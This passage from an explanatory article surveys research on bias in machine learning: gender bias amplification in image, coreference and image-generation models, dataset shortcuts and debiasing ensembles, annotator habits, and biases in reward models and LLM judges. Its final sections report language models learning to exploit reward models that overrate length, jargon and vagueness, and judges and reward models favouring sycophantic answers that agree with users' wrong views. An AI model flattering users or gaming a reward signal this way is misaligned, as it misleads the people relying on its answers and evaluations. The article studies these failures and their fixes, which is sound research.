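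They also found a much simpler correction. The COCO model reported a man in 75.6 per cent of images, when the true figure was 71.2. Moving the cut-off for "man" until the overall rates matched reduced amplification, as measured by the 2017 formula, from 0.040 to 0.001, while the Lagrangian method reduced it only to 0.021. So most of the measured effect on COCO came from the model predicting "man" too often overall, and adjusting one cut-off corrected this better than dozens of separate limits. The 0.001 doesn't prove that the bias was gone, because the formula counts cases like the oven with the wrong sign.

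### Binary labels and the training ratio as target

All of these figures use two gender categories, which people assigned by looking at photographs. Zhao and colleagues acknowledged this in a footnote and wrote that a deployed system would need a finer analysis. Their formula can be applied to more than two groups, but Wang and Russakovsky constructed a three-group example in which the model clearly exaggerates two of the associations and the score is still zero. They also questioned whether an image system should predict gender at all. A system that doesn't predict gender can't amplify bias from object to gender, but researchers would still need gender labels, ideally supplied by the people pictured, to test for amplification from gender to object.

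The choice of target is a more basic problem. The survey *Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision* (2024) points out that removing amplification reduces bias only to the level in the training set. A perfect correction for cooking would still label two thirds of cooks as women. That target is defensible when the labels are true and the task is to reproduce them, because a perfectly accurate model then has zero amplification and fairness doesn't conflict with accuracy. It is a poor target when the data record past unfairness. Wang and Russakovsky give the example of COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Its amplification was close to zero at almost every threshold, but its false alarm rate differed widely between two racial groups.

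When a prediction has no correct answer, measured bias amplification depends on the baseline chosen. Wang and Russakovsky had a language model fill in missing pronouns in sentences about occupations, and scored the same outputs against several baselines. Amplification from occupation to pronoun was 0.137 relative to an equal split between men and women, 0.037 relative to Wikipedia, and −0.125 relative to US labour statistics. A positive score means the model amplified bias relative to the baseline, and a negative score means it reduced bias.

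### Pronouns and word vectors

Yatskar and the same collaborators next turned from images to coreference, the task of working out which words refer to the same person or thing. *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2018) introduced WinoBias, a test of 3,160 sentences about people in 40 occupations. In "The developer corrected the secretary because she made a mistake", the pronoun refers to the secretary, and it still would if it were "he". The "she" version fits the stereotype, since 95 per cent of US secretaries were women, and the "he" version goes against it. A fair system should do equally well on both.

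The three systems tested scored on average 21.1 points higher on the stereotypical cases, measured by F1, which combines the share of a system's links that are right with the share of the right links it finds. One likely source of the gap was the training text, in which over 80 per cent of the people referred to by a gendered pronoun were male. The remedy was to replace names in the text with placeholders, add a copy with the genders swapped, and train the systems on both versions, using word vectors that other researchers had adjusted to remove gender associations.

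A year later, the group tested ELMo, which represents each word by a vector that depends on the rest of the sentence. In *Gender Bias in Contextualized Word Embeddings*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2019) counted 5.3 million male pronouns and 1.6 million female ones in ELMo's training text. A classifier given only the vector for an occupation word identified the person's gender correctly 95.1 per cent of the time for men and 80.6 per cent for women. ELMo's vectors for words like "engineer" therefore contained information about gender from the rest of the sentence, more reliably for men.

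The table shows the gap in F1 between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical cases on the WinoBias development set. The first column is for sentences that require knowledge of the world, and the second for sentences in which grammar also helps:

| System | World knowledge only | Grammar helps |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | 39.2 | 21.3 |
| Hand-designed features | 10.6 | 15.7 |
| Neural | 26.6 | 13.5 |
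| Neural, swapped text and adjusted vectors | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| Neural with ELMo | 29.6 | 7.1 |
| Neural with ELMo, swapped text and adjusted vectors | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Neural with ELMo, averaged vectors | 11.1 | 1.1 |

ELMo slightly widened the gap on the harder sentences and roughly halved it on the easier ones. The last row shows a way to reduce bias without retraining. It averages the vectors from each test sentence with those from a gender-swapped copy, and works well only when the system can also use grammatical cues.

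WinoBias measures unequal accuracy, not amplification, because it doesn't compare results with the gender ratio in the training data. It is also deliberately difficult. When the team swapped the genders in ordinary text, the neural system's score fell only from 66.4 to 65.9, because stereotypes had little effect when the text gave better evidence.

### Does balancing the data help?

In *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018) tried to reduce bias by balancing COCO and imSitu, using models that no longer had to predict gender. This required a new measure, leakage, which is how accurately a second network, the "attacker", can predict the gender of the person in an image. One attacker uses only the image's true labels, and another uses only the model's outputs. Amplification is how much more accurate the second attacker is than the first, after random errors are added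 to the true labels until they are only as accurate as the model.

| Training data | Gender guessed from labels | Gender guessed from model | Amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, all | 60.5% | 70.5% | 9.9 |
| COCO, balanced | 52.9% | 63.2% | 10.4 |
| imSitu, all | 56.5% | 76.9% | 20.5 |
| imSitu, balanced | 53.2% | 74.8% | 21.6 |

Guessing at random would score 50 per cent. Balancing made the labels almost uninformative about gender, but barely changed the amplification. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models rely on unlabelled features of the images. If children often appear in cooking pictures, a model may treat a child as a sign of cooking. Children also appear more often with women, so the model will over-predict cooking for women even if the training set has equal numbers of male and female cooks.

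The comparison is somewhat uneven because the attacker on the model receives a numerical score for every category, while the attacker on the dataset receives only a yes or no. Scores can carry more information, so some of the measured amplification may come from that difference. Even so, the result is strong evidence that balancing labels is not a complete solution.

The team's own solution was adversarial training, in which a "critic" network learns to predict gender from the model's internal features, while the model learns to recognise objects or actions and make the critic fail. Amplification fell from 9.9 to 4.6 on COCO and from 20.5 to 6.6 on imSitu, while F1 fell by 1.2 and 2.3 points respectively. Blacking out the people in COCO images reduced amplification less and lowered accuracy more. The 2017 correction did not reduce amplification by this measure, which went from 12.9 to 13.2.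 It changed the model's final choices but not the information about gender that the network extracted from the picture.

Later work hasn't settled the question. *DPA* (2024) shows that the directional formula always gives zero on a balanced dataset, however biased the predictions are, so that formula would have missed this finding. DPA instead measures how well one attribute predicts another, which is similar to leakage.

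### What studies of newer models find

Newer models have replaced all the systems above, so the results from 2017 to 2019 are now mainly of historical interest. Image generators and chatbots may also amplify bias, but researchers often compare their output with labour statistics instead of training data. If women appear less often in the output than in the workforce, the cause could be the training data, the model or both.

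Even a comparison with the training data can mislead. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, studied an early version of the image generator Stable Diffusion. Women were 25 per cent of the engineers in its training images and 10 per cent of the engineers it generated. But people tend to mention gender in a caption when it is unexpected, and women were also 10 per cent of the engineers in training images whose captions didn't mention gender. Across 62 occupations, apparent amplification was 12.57 percentage points. It fell to 4.35 points when the researchers used only training images whose captions resembled their prompts and didn't mention gender. When they used the training captions as prompts, amplification was 0.68 points, or 2.05 for captions without gender words.

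Image generators can underrepresent women by a wide margin compared with the US workforce. In *Newer Is Not Fairer*, Gupta and Brown (2026) generated 8,000 images of 20 occupations with four generations of Stable Diffusion. On average, women's share of the images was below their share of US jobs by 27.1, 27.6, 31.2 and 20.4 percentage points, from the oldest model to the newest. Results for other generators vary widely. In *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (2025), Gen-4 exaggerated the imbalance in US jobs by 43.81 per cent, while Nova Canvas and Titan G1 V2 reduced it. One cause of bias is guidance, a setting that makes an image follow its prompt more closely. *Stay Fair!* (2026) finds that guidance in Stable Diffusion 3 strengthened the skew towards the majority gender in 75.0 per cent of cases for mostly male jobs and 70.8 per cent for mostly female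 ones.

*Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous* (2026) covers ten language models released between April 2025 and June 2026. Most favoured one gender to some degree, but which one, and how strongly, varied by model.

OLMo 3's makers published its training data, which lets researchers study its bias more closely. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) asked a small version of the model for stories about workers of unstated gender. They tested it before and after each of the three stages that turn a raw text predictor into an assistant. The odds that the worker was a woman rose to 2.31 times their starting level after the first stage, 2.77 times after the second and 3.14 times after the third. Women were over-represented relative to their share of US jobs in all but the most male-dominated occupations.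 The first stage's training examples don't explain this, because female words were only 7.7 per cent more common in them than male words, and most mentions of the tested occupations were male. Stereotypes remained, with carpenters still almost always men and secretaries usually women.

Newer models can still amplify bias by committing to one answer. In *When the Top Answer Decides*, Havinga (2026) tested six models that make quick choices for other software, which acts on the highest-scoring option. Asked who wrote a child's phrase that gave no clue to gender, one model gave "girl" an average probability of 0.59, but chose "girl" 89 per cent of the time when its top answer was a girl or a boy. In decisions about people, such as loans and visas, the effects were small. Swapping a man for a woman changed between 1 and 3.5 per cent of the top answers, and five of the six models slightly favoured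 women. The models' makers advise acting only on confident answers, but those answers can be more stereotyped. On questions with too little information to answer, this filter raised the stereotyped share of one model's answers from 76 to 85 per cent but lowered another's from 72 to 67.

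## Superficial cues in datasets, annotators and preference models

Gender is only one of the cues that a model can use in place of the right evidence. In textual entailment, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. If nearly all the contradictions in the training data contain the word "not", a model can score well just by looking for that word. It will then wrongly label a pair like "The shop is closed" and "The shop is not open" as a contradiction. A test set collected in the same way won't reveal the problem, because the word predicts the answer there too.

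### Training against a known bias

Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, proposed a defence for cases where researchers already know what the misleading cue is:

1. **Train a bias-only model**, which sees the cue and nothing else. For questions about images, the cue was the type of question, such as "How many", and the model never saw the picture.
2. **Train the main model in an ensemble with it.** The ensemble multiplies the two models' probabilities for each answer. Training adjusts only the main model, to make the combined prediction right.
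3. **Use the main model alone** at test time.

The combined probability of an answer is proportional to *p* × *b*, where *p* is the main model's probability for that answer and *b* is the bias-only model's. Suppose that when "not" appears, the bias-only model gives contradiction 90 per cent and the other two answers 5 per cent each. If the pair is a contradiction, a main model that rates all three answers equally already produces a combined 90 per cent, so it gains little by learning about "not". If the right answer is entailment, the main model must rate entailment more than 18 times as likely as contradiction for entailment to have the higher combined probability, which pushes the main model towards other evidence.

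Multiplying in this way assumes that the cue and the rest of the evidence are independent once the right answer is known, which is often false. A second version therefore learns how far to trust the bias-only model on each example, using

log *p* + *g*(*x*) log *b*

where *g*(*x*) is the learned level of trust. For a question about how many animals were in a picture, where the answer was 2 (the usual answer to "How many"), *g* was 5.61. For one about birds, where the answer was 17, it was 0.17. Training can also push *g* towards zero everywhere, which lets the main model absorb the bias after all, so the team added a penalty to discourage this.

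The paper's abstract reports gains of 12 and 9 points, which come from different tests:

| Test | Measure | Ordinary training | Ensemble training |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-CP v2 | Accuracy (%) | 39.18 | 52.05 |
| Adversarial SQuAD | F1 | 42.54 | 51.84 |

VQA-CP consists of questions about images, split so that the usual answers differ between the training and test sets. For example, the most common answer to "What sport" questions is "tennis" in training and "skiing" in the test. Adversarial SQuAD is a reading test in which each passage contains an extra sentence that resembles the question but doesn't answer it. F1 here measures how much the words of the model's answer overlap with those of the correct one.

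Both gains somewhat overstate how well the method works. The team had no separate data with the same domain shift, so they used the test sets to choose the strength of the penalty. They also tailored the bias-only model for SQuAD to the way the distracting sentences were written, and without that tailoring the score was 48.30. On ordinary SQuAD passages, the method lowered F1 from 80.61 to 75.94, as expected after removing a cue that works there. Ensembles weren't always the best choice. On HANS, a set of entailment pairs with heavily overlapping words, a BERT model did better when the team instead gave less weight to training examples that the bias-only model got right.

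### When nobody knows the bias in advance

The obvious limitation is that someone has to identify the bias first. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2020), in *Learning to Model and Ignore Dataset Bias with Mixed Capacity Ensembles*, replaced that knowledge with an assumption, that dataset biases tend to be simpler than the patterns that hold elsewhere. They trained a small model and a large one together to minimise

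error of the ensemble + 0.2 × error of the small model

The extra term encourages the small model to learn whatever simple patterns it can, which leaves the complex ones to the large model. A further constraint discourages the two models from learning the same thing by requiring each model's final layer to make the best prediction it can from that model's own features. Information present in both is then counted twice, which makes the combined prediction worse. At test time, again, only the large model is used.

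On VQA-CP, with a newer main model than in 2019, accuracy rose from 57.65 to 68.44 per cent. When the team instead trained the main model alongside a hand-built bias-only model, as in 2019, accuracy reached 70.32 per cent. Some simple patterns are worth keeping, such as answering "How many" questions with a number, so the team let the small model rule out very unlikely answers. Without that step, accuracy was 66.10 per cent.

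The gains on entailment were smaller. On MNLI, a large entailment dataset, a classifier that saw only the second sentence of each pair was right 54 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for guessing. On the pairs this classifier got wrong, the new method raised accuracy from 75.62 to 77.58 per cent.

The method still relies on some prior knowledge, because the team used examples with the test's domain shift to choose the value of 0.2, although the same value worked for every task. It also won't catch a bias that is too complex for the small model. KnoBo avoids assuming that biases are simple by fixing a classifier's concepts in advance, but it needs a body of expert knowledge.

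### The people who write the data

Some misleading cues come from the habits of the people who write training examples. In *Cascading Biases*, Malaviya, Bhatia and Yatskar (2022) had 73 crowd workers write 1,225 multiple-choice questions about Wikipedia passages. The instructions were to make the questions hard. The researchers recorded time and keystrokes, and looked for signs of three mental shortcuts known from psychology:

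- **Satisficing**, or settling for something good enough. The signs were little time spent and little text written.
- **Availability**, or using whatever comes to mind first. The signs were putting the correct answer first among the options, or taking it from the first or last sentence of the passage.
- **Representativeness**, or relying on similarity. The signs were reusing the same wording from one question to the next, or copying from the passage.

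The researchers averaged each measure over all of a worker's questions and also combined the measures into one score. These measures don't prove that a worker took a shortcut, because someone may think for a long time and then write a short question. To check the measures, the researchers gave 49 of the workers cognitive reflection tests, which are puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. The measures correlated moderately with the test results, and the combined score correlated most strongly.

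Workers who relied more on shortcuts wrote questions that were easier to answer by shortcuts. A model that never saw the passages answered 42.44 per cent of all the questions correctly, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. This model and other deliberately limited ones did better on questions from workers with high shortcut scores, especially on the availability and representativeness measures. When Malaviya and colleagues read the questions, they found that those from high-scoring workers were more often invalid and more often required only matching words with the passage, while those from other workers more often required combining several sentences.

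The habits also affected models trained on the questions. A model trained on questions from the third of workers with the highest combined scores answered 83.40 per cent of the remaining questions correctly, compared with 86.94 per cent for models trained on the same number of questions from randomly chosen workers. Most of the individual measures gave a gap of about three points. Putting the correct answer first made hardly any difference, and reusing wording made none.

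It would be hard to act on this by dismissing workers, because 68 per cent of them were in the top quarter on at least one measure. Passage length and the number of questions a worker had already written didn't predict shortcuts, so there was no obvious change to make to the task. The researchers instead recommended recording such measures of workers and publishing them with the data. Their evidence comes from a single kind of task, though most of the measures also identified easier questions in a second collection, with passages from other sources.

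### Preference models and their five biases

People also supply training data by comparing answers. Their choices train preference models, which score or compare answers in place of human judges. A language model trained to produce answers that a preference model scores highly can learn to exploit any feature the preference model overrates. In evaluation, a preference model judges which of two language models gave the better answer, and overrating a feature can lead it to choose the worse one.

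A preference model that gives each answer a numerical score is called a reward model. If *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the scores of two answers, the predicted probability that people prefer the first is σ(*s*₁ − *s*₂), where σ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A language model can also compare the two answers directly, by reading both and naming the better one.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested both kinds for five biases. Yatskar is the senior author, and the paper appeared at ICLR, a major machine learning conference, in 2026. The five features were:

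| Feature | What the exaggerated answer does |
|---|---|
| Length | Uses more words without adding substance |
| Structure | Sets out the content as a list |
| Jargon | Uses technical terms that the question doesn't need |
| Sycophancy | Agrees with the user and echoes their views |
| Vagueness | Makes many general claims instead of a few specific ones |

For each feature, the team had GPT-4o, a language model, answer 100 questions. GPT-4o then rewrote each answer to exaggerate the feature, and rewrote that version to remove it. The team compared the two rewrites with each other because any side effects of rewriting would have appeared on only one side of a comparison with the original answer.

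If *mᵢ* is 1 when the preference model chooses the exaggerated answer in pair *i* and 0 when it doesn't, and *hᵢ* is the same for the majority of human judges, then over *N* pairs

skew = (1/*N*) Σ *mᵢ*

miscalibration = (1/*N*) Σ |*mᵢ* − *hᵢ*|

Suppose ten pairs of answers differ in length. The model chooses the longer answer in six pairs, and people choose it in four, three of which are among the model's six. The model's skew is 60 per cent and people's is 40 per cent. They disagree on four pairs, three where only the model chose the longer answer and one where only people did, so miscalibration is 40 per cent. The ideal skew is the same as people's, which need not be 50 per cent or zero. A model can match people's skew and still be badly miscalibrated if it chooses the longer answer in different pairs from people.

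### What the preference models chose

The team tested four reward models, all trained on a collection of human preferences called Skywork and built on Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-27B, Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-8B. The three language-model judges were GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Three people judged each pair.

The reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4 per cent of pairs. They chose the longer answer 60.1 per cent of the time, while people chose it 33.7 per cent of the time. They chose the answer with more jargon 47.5 per cent of the time, compared with 20.9 per cent for people. Miscalibration was above 50 per cent for jargon and vagueness. For jargon, this is no better than chance, since a model that picked the answer with more jargon at random 47.5 per cent of the time would disagree with people on about 49 per cent of pairs. Structure was much less of a problem,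 because the reward models chose the list 89.5 per cent of the time and people chose it about as often.

The language-model judges differed most from the reward models on sycophancy. The judges chose the sycophantic answer in roughly 75 to 85 per cent of pairs, compared with about 50 per cent for people. The reward models chose it slightly less often than people did.

Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the source of these biases in 2,500 comparisons from the Skywork data. When only one of the two answers was a list, people had chosen it 65.5 per cent of the time. For jargon the figure was 54.4 per cent, a slight preference that a reward model could learn and exaggerate. On the rewritten pairs, people were slightly less likely to choose the answer with more of a feature (an average correlation of −0.12), while a reward model was more likely to choose it (+0.36).

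This is only indirect evidence that the training data caused the biases, but later work supports the idea. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) trained the same reward model on 25 overlapping subsets of the data to compare its performance on a pair with and without that pair in training. The models memorised incidental features of each collection, such as the style of the language model that wrote an answer, and relied too heavily on simple cues like length when judging new pairs. Small leanings in human votes may matter for sycophancy too. *The State of HUMAINE*, a report from Prolific, the company that recruited most of the judges for *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, found that people reward substance over flattery by 2.5 to 1, but that training on their pooled votes still makes models sycophantic.

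### Retraining on counterfactual pairs

To correct this, the team trained the reward models further on examples in which only the worse answer had the feature. They took Skywork comparisons in which neither answer had the feature and used GPT-4o to add it to the answer that people had rejected. They trained on 500 to 1,000 such examples per feature, in some cases mixed with ordinary comparisons.

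Average miscalibration fell from 39.4 to 32.5 per cent. The average gap between the models' skew and people's fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, barely changed. The averages hide large differences between features, shown here in percentage points:

| Feature | Change in skew | Change in miscalibration | 95% interval for miscalibration |
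|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to +11.0 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to +18.7 |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to +14.9 |

Only the improvements for vagueness and jargon are clearly distinguishable from chance. Results for sycophancy and structure probably got slightly worse because the reward models hadn't been choosing sycophantic or structured answers more often than people did. The training examples always count these features against an answer, so they pushed the models below the human rate.

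The intervals are wide because people judged only 100 pairs per feature. The human verdicts were also unreliable for some features. The published agreement rates imply that the three judges were unanimous on just 14 of the 89 length pairs that had a clear majority, so some of the measured miscalibration on length must reflect close calls. Agreement was much higher for vagueness, at 56 of 98 pairs, but those judges were three of the paper's authors, who knew what the study was about.

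The rewrites are another weakness. It is hard to make an answer longer or vaguer without changing anything else. In the paper's example of vagueness, the vague answer is also a series of labelled headings, so a preference model could have chosen it for its layout. GPT-4o also wrote the exaggerated answers for both the retraining and the test, using the same kind of instructions. The reward models may have learned partly to recognise GPT-4o's way of exaggerating, which would make the improvement look larger than it would be on naturally vague or jargon-filled answers.

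### Newer reward models and the trouble with single fixes

All three language-model judges belong to an older generation, so their results are weak evidence about current ones. No one seems to have directly replicated the study, but other researchers have tested newer reward models for similar biases. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) found that several of them have the opposite length bias and favour shorter answers. On school maths problems, these models were more likely to prefer a wrong answer to a correct one if the correct one was long. Their makers had selected the training data to remove the preference for long answers, and appear to have overcorrected.

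Sycophancy has proved harder to remove than biases about length and expressions of uncertainty. Fein and colleagues gave five reward models questions that the models could judge correctly, then added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models favoured the user's wrong answer in 24 to 63 per cent of cases. Removing a single direction from a model's internal representation reduced the length and uncertainty biases, but it failed for sycophancy because it also made the models less likely to agree with users who were right.

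Like Clark and colleagues' 2019 work, counterfactual retraining requires someone to identify the bias first. *DynaCF* (2026) makes this criticism of many existing fixes for reward models and argues for diagnosing shortcuts during training instead.

Fixing one bias can also make another worse. In *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), Lamparth, Fein and colleagues trained a language model with a reward model's scores minus a penalty for length. Its average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens (words or parts of words), but its stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56 to 41 per cent. One likely reason is that hedging makes answers longer and reward models already tend to score it lower.

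Lamparth and colleagues also proved that no test on a fixed set of answers can distinguish a real fix from one that moves the problem elsewhere. To tell them apart, researchers have to train a language model on the corrected scores, or at least use the scores to select its answers, and then check for changes in other features. None of the 30 published fixes that Lamparth's group reviewed came with enough evidence of this kind. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* wasn't among the 30, but its tests of retraining also used only fixed sets of answers.
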